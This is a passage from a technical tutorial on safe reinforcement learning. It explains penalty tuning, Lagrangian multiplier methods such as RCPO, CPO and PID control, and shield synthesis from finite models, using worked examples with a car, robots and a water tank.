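Raising the penalty sometimes makes little difference. *MC-CPO* (2026) trained a simulated tutoring system that was rewarded for keeping students engaged and penalized for harming their learning. The paper warns that if the engagement reward outweighs the penalties, exploiting it can remain the best policy. Yet in its larger experiments, changing the size of the penalties from 0.05 to 5 had no noticeable effect. After such a result, a designer should check that violations trigger the penalty before trying larger values.

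### Too large: the learner stops trying

When the penalty is too large, the learner can avoid violations by not doing the task, and a graph of violations alone makes this failure look like a success. *Trajectory First* (2025) deliberately produced an extreme case by sharply raising the collision penalty for a simulated robot that had to press a button. With an existing training method, the robot learned to avoid touching anything, including the button, and its final return was close to zero. A second method first searched for trajectories that reached the button and started training from those. All the policies it produced solved the task, although their returns also fell.

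The range of penalties that work can be narrow. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trained therapy chatbots, tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 for unsafe replies. The violation rate was 0.43 with no penalty and 0.13 with a penalty of 0.1. At 0.2 and above, the total reward often became negative early in training and the updates became unstable.

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. In the example with three routes, a beginner that earns 10 per trip but crashes on one trip in 20 does better to stay parked if the penalty is above 200. Once it crashes on only one trip in 2,000, driving beats parking at any penalty below 20,000. The designer could start at 100, which is too small to make the careful route worthwhile, and raise the penalty above 1,000 once the vehicle can drive.

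### Why a yes-or-no cost teaches slowly

Most designers give a fixed penalty for a violation and no penalty otherwise. The learner then gets the same signal one cell from a wall as it does a hundred cells away, and the signal changes only when the learner hits the wall.

The information also travels backwards slowly. Take a learner that keeps a table of values, starts them all at zero, and updates each one using the best value available in the next state. The fatal decision at d = 5 and v = 3 is to hold speed, which leads to d = 2. Before the penalty can affect the estimate for that decision, the learner has to find out that every continuation ends badly:

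1. Holding speed again at d = 2 causes one crash.
2. Braking at d = 2 leads to d = 0 and v = 2, where there are three possible actions. Each one causes a crash, and the learner has to try all three.
3. It has to brake at d = 2 once more to carry that news back, which causes a fifth crash.

The estimate at d = 5 changes only on the next trip, when the car is already on its way to a sixth crash. Replaying stored steps reduces the minimum to four crashes, and a neural network may generalize from fewer. A penalty that grows with the depth of the violation reflects how bad a crash was, but the learner still receives it only after crashing.

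Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, replaced the yes-or-no cost with a measure of how often the policy would make a bad choice in nearby states. The designer writes rules such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". Each rule covers a region of possible sensor readings and names one forbidden action. When the robot enters such a region during training, the algorithm

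1. picks random states from the region,
2. runs the policy network on each of them, without moving the robot,
3. calculates the share of states in which the network chooses the forbidden action, and
4. subtracts that share from the reward.

If the robot has a collision that no rule covers, the algorithm adds a rule that forbids the same action in a small area around that state.

Random sampling was accurate enough for estimating the violation rate. On a set of partly trained networks, an exact verification tool took more than two and a half minutes to find that the policies broke the rules in 76.5% of the covered states. An estimate from 100 random samples took about a twentieth of a second and gave 76.0%.

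Marchesini and colleagues trained small wheeled robots in simulation to reach targets using 11 laser distance readings and no map. They used PPO, a standard training algorithm, with no penalty, with a yes-or-no penalty and with the new measure, as well as a version that adjusts its penalty weight automatically. They ran the training ten times per method. The table shows how the trained policies performed in a larger, unfamiliar room with fixed and moving obstacles.

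| Training method | Average goals reached | Average collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Yes-or-no penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| Share of bad choices nearby | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Automatically adjusted weight | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The new penalty therefore led to fewer collisions and more goals than the yes-or-no penalty. Its advantage was smaller in the rooms used for training. Marchesini and colleagues added up how often the final policies broke each of three rules, and the total fell from 1.21 to 1.11 with fixed obstacles and from 0.44 to 0.31 with moving ones. Those differences are small compared with the variation between training runs.

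Unlike a plain penalty, the method also requires the designer to know which actions are dangerous in which situations. Each automatically added rule forbids only one action, even if several would cause a crash. Marchesini and colleagues claim no guarantee for the resulting policy.

### A change of scale

Only the size of the penalty relative to the reward matters. If someone multiplies the car's reward by 10, the penalty needed at d = 5 and v = 3 rises from 1.2 to 12, so a penalty of 3.7, which used to be ample, is now too small. The code that defines the penalty hasn't changed, so the mistake is easy to miss.

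The penalty weight also needs retuning if the cost changes. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) trained an agent to explore while avoiding holes. After reducing the cost of falling into a hole, the paper had to increase the penalty weight to get similar results.

Software can also change the reward scale automatically. *SafeExplorer* (2026) ran two comparison methods with a setting that normalizes the rewards but not the costs. Those methods adjust their own penalty weights, but with that setting a fixed weight would become stronger or weaker relative to a given reward as the spread of rewards changed during training. Changing the discount factor or the amount of random exploration also moves the threshold, so a designer who changes any of these should retune the penalty.

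### Several penalties at once

Real tasks often have separate penalties for collisions, speeding, energy use and so on. Trying five values for one penalty takes five experiments, but trying every combination of five values for each of three penalties takes 125.

Penalties can overlap or work against each other. Knox and colleagues describe a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, which penalizes the car twice for the same damage. They also found a paper that penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. De Cooman and Suykens (2024), in *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints*, warn more generally that tuning the reward to fix behavior in one region can cause unwanted behavior elsewhere.

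A hand-designed reward can fail even when it has only two terms. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot with six wheeled, telescopic legs to stand up from random starting positions without falling. They designed five reward functions by hand, each with a penalty of 1 for falling and a different formula for rewarding an upright pose. All five failed. The robot learned to stand up when they replaced the reward with a list of constraints and let the algorithm set the weights. They don't claim that no reward function would work, and a different penalty for falling might have helped, since they only tried 1.

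*TherapyGym* avoided most of this problem by using one shared penalty for four kinds of unsafe reply, which left only one number to tune. But a shared penalty treats all four kinds as equally serious.

### The alive bonus

Many walking tasks give the robot an "alive bonus" for each step it stays upright, and losing that bonus can penalize a fall much more than the explicit penalty does. With a bonus of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, a robot that falls can lose up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in discounted future bonuses. A designer who adds an explicit penalty of 5 may conclude that 5 is enough, although the lost bonus accounts for nearly all of the total penalty. Lowering γ to 0.9 would then cut the lost bonus to at most 10.

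Standard test tasks also differ in the reward they give on the step where the robot fails. According to *SafeExplorer*, one version of the half-cheetah loses 1 point on that step, and a four-legged robot called Go1 gets 0. The ant still receives its bonus of 1, minus small deductions for effort and contact. A penalty tuned on one of these robots may not suit the others.

The simplest check is to train once with the explicit penalty set to zero. If the robot learns to stay safe anyway, the task reveals little about whether the penalty works. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes both kinds of task in its test suite, some where the policy with the highest reward is safe and others where it is unsafe.

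Removing the bonus can make the task harder to learn. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then scored all the policies without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. Without a bonus, the walker struggled to find a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of the task.

### Unfamiliar states

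If the car trained only on dry roads, nothing in its reward will make it brake earlier on ice. The training curves don't show this problem because they cover only situations that came up in training. Marchesini and colleagues tested for it in a new room, where even the safest policy still had collisions.

Trial-and-error tuning makes the problem worse. As Knox and colleagues point out, it can overfit the reward to the setting in which the designer watched the learner. Designers should therefore test the penalty in situations they didn't use to choose it.

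### What tuning costs

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much computation a thorough search for a penalty weight takes. They tried 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with ten training runs per weight. Each run took about 23 hours on one processor core, so the search took about 5,750 core-hours per task, or 15 days on a 16-core computer. With some further comparisons, the whole study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 core-hours.

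The best weight depended heavily on the task, even though Spoor and colleagues corrected for differences in the scale of rewards and costs. For the four navigation tasks, they picked the best fixed weight for each of two cost limits, but the average cost was still over the limit in four of those eight cases.

A coarser search is much cheaper. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000, roughly tripling each time. It used a simple rule to choose among them:

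1. Find the largest weight up to which the return stays above 75% of what the learner earns with no penalty.
2. Among the weights up to that one, discard any whose return is clearly lower than with no penalty.
3. Of those left, take the one with the fewest violations.

The largest acceptable weight in the first step was 1 in one task, 10 in two tasks and 30 in the other two. Two of the five tasks involved reaching a goal, each with a different robot, and the limit was 30 for one robot and 10 for the other. So a weight that worked on one robot is only a rough guide for the next.

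### Why designers still use penalties

The main argument for penalties is that they need no model of the system. They also work with almost any training algorithm. Marchesini and colleagues add that a penalty does not need a second value function to predict future costs, and that a learner can train such a function only by visiting unsafe states.

Penalties looked weak in older experiments. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), learners without a safeguard, including one trained with the best of several penalties, often broke the constraint and often failed to learn the task. A layer that corrected unsafe actions prevented every violation.

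The 2026 results of Yun and colleagues are more favorable to hand-tuned penalties. On the quadrotor task, the high-penalty version was safe in 99.9% of test episodes, compared with 59% and 70% for two methods designed for constrained problems. Its typical position error was 1.14 m, slightly worse than the low-penalty version's 1.00 m, though their safeguarded policy's error was 0.59 m. In the few episodes that broke the constraint, the quadrotor exceeded the 3 m ceiling by at most 4 mm. For a task like this, a designer could train with the ceiling set a few centimeters lower and test whether the remaining violations disappear.

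## Letting the training algorithm set the penalty

A designer can set a limit on violations and let the training algorithm find the penalty weight, instead of tuning the weight by hand. The algorithm measures violations during training, raises the weight when they exceed the limit, and lowers it when they fall below the limit. A weight adjusted this way is called a multiplier and written λ.

### The constrained problem and its multiplier

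A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with a cost for each step and a limit on the expected total cost. For the car, the cost can be 1 on the step when it crashes and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost is then the probability of a crash, and a limit of 0.1 allows a crash on one trip in ten. The best policy has the highest expected return among those that stay within the limit.

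The usual way to solve this problem is to fold the limit into the objective, which gives a formula called the Lagrangian:

L = expected return − λ × (expected cost − limit), with λ ≥ 0

The learner chooses a policy to make L large, and the algorithm chooses λ to make L small. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy respects the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the policy's return. The policy whose lowest L is highest therefore solves the constrained problem. At any fixed λ, the limit only adds a constant to L, so the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a penalty of λ per unit of cost.

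In practice, the algorithm adjusts λ a little after each batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − limit))

The step size η sets how strongly λ reacts. With η = 0.5, a limit of 0.1 and λ starting at 0, four batches might go like this:

| Measured cost | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | −0.025 | 0.275 |

With a limit of zero, λ can never fall, because the measured cost is never negative. This doesn't matter if the learner finds the best policy for each λ immediately. Suppose the car always starts at d = 5 and v = 3, where the penalty must exceed about 1.2. Such a learner crashes at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1, which raises λ to 1.5, and then never crashes again, so λ stays there. But a real learner that keeps exploring might still crash on 1% of its trips. Each update then adds 0.005 to λ, and 10,000 updates add 50,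 which brings back all the problems of an oversized penalty.

A small positive limit lets λ fall again, but it also changes the problem. With a limit of 0.1, the same perfect learner crashes until λ reaches 1.35. It then drives safely while λ drops by 0.05 per update, and crashes again once λ falls below the threshold. In the long run, one in ten of the policies it learns crashes on every trip. The algorithm is working correctly. Crashing earns the car more than stopping does, so the best policy under a 10% limit crashes as often as the limit allows.

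### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) combines this update with a standard learner in which a critic estimates values and an actor chooses actions. The critic learns fastest, the actor more slowly, and λ changes slowest. The proof depends on these different speeds, because each part can be analyzed as if the slower ones were fixed.

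Tessler and colleagues prove that training almost surely converges to a policy whose expected cost is within the limit. The proof relies mainly on the assumption that any policy where gradient descent on the discounted cost could get stuck is already within the limit. Without this assumption, training still converges, but the resulting policy may exceed the limit. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem applies only to the average cost over episodes, and only at the end of training.

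They compared the method with fixed weights on six simulated robots, aiming to protect the motors by keeping average torque under 25%. This is a limit on effort rather than a state constraint. Each table cell gives the torque, then the reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight 0.1 | Fixed weight 100 | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
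| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The adaptive weight finished well below the limit on the ant and close to it on the other five robots, though slightly over it on three of those five. It is the only method in the table that met the limit on the humanoid. On the walker, however, training with no penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as the adaptive weight.

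The fixed weights were also so widely spaced that they were unlikely to do well. The only other one Tessler and colleagues tried was 0.00001, so they tested nothing between 0.00001 and 0.1, or between 0.1 and 100. A weight of 0.1 was too strong for the half-cheetah and too weak for the swimmer. The experiment therefore does not show that an adaptive weight beats a carefully chosen fixed one.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

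An adaptive weight starts too low and catches up only after violations have happened. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy within the limit during training as well. Their algorithm, CPO, doesn't carry λ over from one update to the next. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate how a small change to it would affect the return and the cost.
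2. Find the change that raises the estimated return most while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. This calculation produces a new multiplier from scratch.
3. If no such change exists, take a step that only reduces the cost.
4. Shrink the step until the estimates confirm that it respects the limit.

They prove that after an exact update of this kind

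expected cost ≤ limit + √(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

Here δ is the largest average change allowed in the policy, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. The quantity ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses every action after it.

This bound is weak when the discount factor γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term is 1,400ε. If each unsafe step counts as 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.07. The practical algorithm also replaces the exact update with approximations. Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety margin, which counts the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon against the learner.

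The tests of CPO used simulated robots that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone, and robots that collected apples among bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit for most of training. Training with an ordinary multiplier, λ, usually met the limit eventually but violated it along the way. On the four-legged ant, for example, this method looked adequate until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th update. Violations then earned much more reward, and λ could not rise fast enough to offset it. Starting λ at 1,000 prevented violations in the simpler tasks but could substantially reduce the return.

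The range of useful fixed weights can be narrow. With a weight of 1, the same ant accumulated enormous costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

### What the Safety Gym results compared

CPO lost its advantage in a larger test. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym and ran five algorithms on its 18 constrained tasks, with three training runs per task. The robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, of which no more than 25 on average could be unsafe.

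Of the five algorithms, PPO and TRPO ignored the cost, two were versions of these with a multiplier added, and the fifth was CPO. The table gives averages relative to plain PPO, which scores 1 in every column. "Excess cost" is how far the final cost exceeded the limit.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
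| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multipliers removed nearly all of the excess cost, while CPO removed less than half. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO, though they also left out CPO's learned safety margin. But on the tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier earned essentially no return, even though plain PPO had learned to walk.

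Massiani and colleagues cite the Safety Gym benchmark as evidence that "penalty methods" can outperform algorithms such as CPO. Both of the successful methods adjusted their penalty weights during training, and the benchmark included no fixed weights. It therefore doesn't support the use of fixed penalties, which are the subject of Massiani and colleagues' own theorem.

### Feedback-controlled multipliers

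An ordinary multiplier λ tends to oscillate. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain why by comparing it to a feedback controller, such as the one that keeps an oven at a set temperature. The ordinary update adds up all past errors, which engineers call integral control. λ therefore keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, and peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The large λ then pushes the cost far below the limit, λ shrinks, and the cycle repeats.

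Their remedy is to add two terms that controllers in industry commonly use:

λ = max(0, K_P × current error + K_I × accumulated error + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The error is the measured cost minus the limit. With K_I = 0.5 and the other two gains at zero, the four batches from the first table again give λ = 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.275. Setting K_P to 0.5 as well gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. This makes the penalty twice as strong after the first bad batch, and it then falls as the cost comes down. The third term reacts when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit.

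In four Safety Gym tasks, the proportional term reduced violations during training across a wide range of values for the integral gain K_I. Stooke and colleagues could also stop the swings by raising K_I alone, but then the penalty weight λ jumped between extremes and the return fell. The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the limit. They argue mathematically that the new terms dampen the swings, but they do not guarantee that any policy during training respects the limit.

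The method also needs tuning, which they did by hand. The correct λ grows in proportion to the reward, and so do the gains needed to reach it in the same time. To avoid retuning the gains whenever the reward's scale changes, they rescaled the cost's effect on each update to match the reward's. In one task, learning then looked nearly the same whether they divided the reward by 10, left it alone or multiplied it by 10.

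### When safe and unsafe policies tie

Even a multiplier that settles at exactly the right value can leave the learner with an unsafe policy. Massiani and colleagues show this with a small example in which a learner can either stay where it is for a reward of 0 or take a reward of 1 and fail on the next step. The discount factor is 0.1, so a failure one step later counts as 0.1, and the limit on this discounted risk is 0.01. If the problem is treated as a single choice, the best policy within the limit takes the reward with probability 0.1, which gives a discounted risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

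Now replace the limit with a penalty P for failing. Taking the reward is worth 1 − 0.1P:

- If P is below 10, the best policy always fails.
- If P is above 10, the best policy never fails.
- If P is exactly 10, both actions are worth 0, and so is every mixture of them.

The correct multiplier is therefore 10, but at that value a policy that always fails scores the same as one that never does, so the penalized reward doesn't favor the intended 10% mixture. The perfect learner with the 10% limit had the same problem. Its policies met the limit on average, but each one was either completely safe or certain to crash, so a designer who deploys the last policy from such a run could get either kind.

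Massiani and colleagues also explain why this problem disappears in a deterministic system when the allowed risk is zero. The learner then has no risk allowance to divide between safe and unsafe actions. It faces an ordinary problem inside the viability kernel, so a penalty above the threshold leaves no tie.

### Giving the learner its remaining budget

An average limit also permits very uneven behavior. A robot that touches no hazards in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth meets a limit of 25. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, replace the average with a budget that every episode must respect. They add the remaining budget z to the state and update it after each step:

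z ← (z − cost)/γ

Here γ is a separate discount factor for costs, and dividing by it accounts for later costs counting less. With a budget of 2 and γ = 0.9, a first violation that costs 1 leaves 1.11, and another immediately afterward leaves 0.12. Once z is negative, the learner receives a large penalty on every step instead of the normal reward. A policy that receives z as an input can take risks while budget remains and become careful once it runs out.

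Sootla and colleagues prove that as this penalty grows, the best achievable value approaches the value for an infinite penalty, which would rule out exceeding the budget with probability 1. Training runs use a finite penalty, so they only approximate this guarantee. The method works with any standard learner because it changes the environment instead of the algorithm. A designer can also vary the budget during training to get a single policy that works for a range of budgets.

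But for a rule such as "never crash", the budget is zero from the start and changes only at the moment of the crash. The extra state variable then gives no warning, and the method amounts to an ordinary large penalty.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), similarly adds the cost so far to the state. If an episode's total cost exceeds its limit, the learner loses λ times that total. Jiang and colleagues divide this penalty by γᵗ, where t is the current step, to cancel the discounting. For the car at d = 5 and v = 3, this lowers the necessary penalty from about 1.2 to about 0.87, which is the difference in return between the crashing plan and the safe one. The penalties the learner receives can still be very large, because at γ = 0.9 dividing by γᵗ multiplies a penalty on step 100 by about 37,600.

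Their theorems also cover random systems. To keep the probability of an over-limit episode at or below α, it is enough to have

λ ≥ (best return with no constraint − best return with no over-limit episodes)/(α × cost limit)

We can check this on the vehicle from the previous section, which could stay put, take a careful route or take a shortcut. Its best return is 11 without a constraint and 0 if it must avoid all risk. If a crash costs 1 and the cost limit is just below 1, keeping the risk at or below 0.001 takes a weight of slightly more than 11,000. With a weight of 12,000, the vehicle takes the careful route, which has a risk of 0.0005.

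But the theorem guarantees only that the policy stays within the limit, and such a policy may be useless. On the more dangerous road, the careful route had a risk of 0.010. With an allowed risk of 0.0105, the formula gives a weight of about 1,050, and at that weight the vehicle stays at home even though the careful route is within the limit.

To avoid too much caution, Jiang and colleagues start with a high weight and multiply it by 0.95 whenever the worst recent episode stays within the limit. Their rule has a minimum weight but cannot raise the weight once it has been lowered, so setting the minimum too low could produce an unsafe policy.

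### A multiplier for each state

Another approach is to give each state its own multiplier. For the car that crashes from only one starting point in a hundred, the average cost is 0.01, so a single multiplier with a limit of 0.1 falls. With separate multipliers and η = 0.5, the multiplier for the bad starting point rises by 0.45 per update because the cost there is 1, while the others stay at zero.

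Using a separate multiplier for each state makes the constraint more precise but gives the algorithm more to learn. A table of multipliers is practical only when there are few states. With continuous positions and speeds, a neural network has to produce the multipliers, and it can assign too small a multiplier to a dangerous state that rarely appeared in training.

### Ending episodes when the constraint is violated

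The loss of future reward can also serve as the penalty. In *CaT* (2024), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues reduce all the reward from a violation onward, as if the episode had ended with some probability. The simulation itself carries on, so the robot can practice recovering. The probability grows with the size of the violation:

termination probability = p_max × (violation/largest recent violation), capped at p_max

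When a robot breaks several constraints at once, the largest of these probabilities applies. With p_max = 0.25, a violation half as large as the recent maximum removes 12.5% of the current and later reward. After ten such steps in a row, 26% of the later reward remains.

This penalty scales with the reward, so multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the robot's loss by 10. It works only if there is enough future reward to lose. Suppose a crash ends the car's reward with certainty, including the reward for the crash step. From d = 5 and v = 3, the best crashing plan earns 1 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1.60, while the safe plan earns 1.54, because the car has so little road left that it has almost no future reward to lose. Adding a bonus of 0.01 per step makes the safe plan better, because the safe car collects the bonus forever. Negative rewards would make crashing more attractive, because a crash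 would end them.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms. They set p_max to 1 for collisions and excessive foot forces. For the other constraints, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. In simulation on flat ground, the robot exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time and earned an average reward of 683. A competing constrained method exceeded the torque limits 8% of the time and earned 593. When they treated every constraint as hard, so that any violation ended all reward, the robot earned a reward of zero. They also ran policies trained with their method on a real robot, which climbed stairs, a steep slope and a high platform.

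The method makes it practical to handle many constraints at once, but it doesn't prove that the agent is safe, and violating a constraint 0.5% of the time is still a lot if the constraint must never fail.

### Deriving the reward from logic or a model

All of these methods depend on the designer writing the cost correctly. When the constraint is a logical rule, a program can generate the cost instead. For the rule that the car must never travel at speed 3 after it has stopped, the automaton from the first section moves to "violated" when the car breaks the rule. The program then assigns a cost of 1, and a multiplier or fixed weight turns the cost into a penalty.

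A generated cost of this kind still comes late. If a verified model identifies the irrecoverable states, the program can also generate an early warning by assigning each state a number f and adding γf(next state) − f(current state) to the reward. Achiam and colleagues briefly derive the well-known result that adding such a term shifts every policy's return by the same amount and so leaves the best policy unchanged.

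For the car, let f be −2 in the irrecoverable states and 0 everywhere else, including after a crash. With γ = 0.9, holding speed at d = 5 and then braking once before the crash produces these extra rewards:

| Step | Extra reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Holds speed and reaches d = 2 | −1.8 | −1.80 |
| Brakes and reaches d = 0 | +0.2 | +0.18 |
| Crashes | +2.0 | +1.62 |

The total is zero, so the crash penalty must still be at least 1.2. But the learner now loses 1.8 on the step where it makes the fatal choice, so it no longer needs several crashes to trace the penalty back to that choice. Penalizing the irrecoverable states would also give an early signal, but nothing would cancel that penalty.

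Generating the reward this way prevents mistakes in writing it. The learned policy can still be unsafe, because training may not find the best policy even when the reward is correct. A designer who has a verified list of irrecoverable states could also use that list to build a shield that blocks the fatal action directly.

### What still needs tuning

Automatic weights replace the search for one number with choices about how that number should move.

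| Method | What the designer still chooses |
|---|---|
| Reward Constrained Policy Optimization | Cost limit, starting λ and three learning rates |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | Cost limit, size of each policy change and any safety margin |
| Feedback-controlled multiplier | Cost limit and three gains |
| Remaining budget in the state | Budget and the penalty for overspending |
| Weight that only falls | Cost limit, starting weight, rate of decrease and minimum |
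| Ending episodes | Largest termination probability for each constraint |

These settings don't always carry over between tasks. Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0.6 for a simulated Mars rover and at 0 for their six robots, and made λ's learning rate 50 times higher for the rover. An adaptive method is still easier to set up when the designer knows the acceptable level of cost, because that limit, unlike most penalty weights, has a meaning outside the algorithm.

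More recent experiments give mixed results on whether adaptive or fixed weights are better. Spoor and colleagues (2025) tuned fixed weights that often missed the cost limit. But in the quadrotor experiment of Yun and colleagues (2026), a high fixed penalty kept far more episodes safe than two methods designed for constrained problems.

The disagreement comes partly from different goals. Spoor and colleagues wanted a particular positive cost, which a fixed weight does not directly control. The quadrotor was supposed to stay below its ceiling at all times, and a large fixed penalty suits that requirement. An adaptive weight is therefore most useful when some violations are acceptable. When none are, a designer can use a short adaptive run to find roughly where λ stops rising, then train again with a fixed penalty somewhat above that value.

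## Computing a shield from a finite model

If a designer has a model of the system with finitely many states, a program can work out which actions to forbid, and nobody has to choose a penalty. The procedure has four steps:

1. Build a model that keeps only what matters for safety.
2. Write the specification, which defines what the system must never do.
3. Compute the safe states, from which the system can obey the specification forever.
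4. For each safe state, list the actions that are certain to lead to another safe state.

The resulting list is the shield.

The model needs only the car's distance from the wall, its speed and the two rules of motion, not the reward. Each irrelevant detail included would multiply the number of states. Goodall and colleagues give the example of a Pac-Man game in which the player collects coins and has to avoid a ghost. The coins don't affect the danger, so the safety model omits them. If there were 20 coins, including them could make the model about a million times larger, because each coin is either collected or not.

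The car's specification is that d must never fall below 0. For a rule that depends on the past, the designer adds the automaton from the first section to the model.

The model lets the program look as far ahead as necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) points out that shields without a model typically look only one or a few steps ahead, although a neural network can learn to estimate safety over longer periods.

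### A game against the environment

Computer scientists treat the third step as a game. On each turn, the system picks an action and the environment picks any outcome the model allows. The system loses if it ever enters the unsafe set. The safe states are those from which the system can avoid losing no matter what the environment does, so they form the worst-case version of the viability kernel.

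The program finds them by elimination:

1. Start with every state outside the unsafe set.
2. Remove each state in which every action could lead out of the remaining set.
3. Repeat the second step until a round removes nothing.

The removal process always finishes because the model has a finite number of states. Every remaining state has an action that keeps the system within the remaining states, so the system can stay there forever. From a removed state, the environment can force a violation within a limited number of steps.

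The car's environment has no choices to make, because each action has only one outcome. The program removes four states in two rounds:

| Round | Removed state | If the car brakes | If it holds its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d = 0, v = 2 | Crash | Crash |
| 1 | d = 0, v = 3 | Crash | Crash |
| 1 | d = 1, v = 3 | Crash | Crash |
| 2 | d = 2, v = 3 | Reaches d = 0, v = 2, which round 1 removed | Crash |

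Speeding up at d = 0 and v = 2 also causes a crash. Round three removes nothing, because the car can enter the state d = 2, v = 3 only from d = 5, where it can always choose a lower speed. These four states match the formula in the first section, but the program found them without using it.

The program then lists the allowed actions, which are the same ones the repaired guard in the first section allowed. For example, holding a speed of 3 requires at least 6 free cells, so at d = 5 and v = 3 the shield allows only braking. The shield prevents the car from holding its speed there regardless of the reward, whereas a penalty had to exceed about 1.2 to make holding speed a bad choice.

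On a wet road, the environment does have choices. Suppose the car may slide one extra cell on any step when it moves. Round one now removes five states: d = 0 and 1 at speed 2, and d = 0, 1 and 2 at speed 3. Round two removes d = 3 and 4 at speed 3. For example, if the car brakes from d = 4 without sliding, it ends up at d = 2 and speed 2, where it can still stop in time. If it slides, it ends up at d = 1, where another slide would cause a crash. The program has to assume the worse outcome, so it removes the state. To hold a speed of 3, the car now needs 9 free cells instead of 6. The result would be the same even if slides happened once in a million steps, because the game ignores probabilities.

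### What the shield guarantees

Any policy that uses only allowed actions obeys the specification, as long as the real system behaves as the model permits. This is true even of an untrained policy that picks allowed actions at random. The shield can show the learner only the allowed actions, or replace a forbidden action after the learner has chosen it.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield never blocks an action unnecessarily. Every blocked action would, in some environment consistent with the model and the observations so far, create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. The learner can therefore still follow the best policy that is certain to obey the constraint.

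The main example is a water tank that holds up to 100 liters and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 liter per second. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 liters per second flow in. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The combined model of the water level and the valve's recent history has 602 states.

The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 liters, because an open valve might let in 6 liters before it can close again, while nothing flows out. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 liters, because the tank could lose 3 liters before the valve can reopen. The program derived both limits from the specification and the flow rates, though an engineer could also work them out by hand.

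### Where the method came from

Shields started out in hardware design. For circuits too complex to verify, *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed enforcing a few critical rules with a small attached component that monitors the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when necessary.

They used the example of a traffic-light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road, with three rules:

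- The two roads must never have green lights at the same time.
- Both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- A green light must not pass directly from one road to the other without both being red in between.

The controller might also use traffic sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but the shield can ignore them. An engineer can therefore certify the shield instead of the controller, and doesn't have to redo the work when the controller changes.

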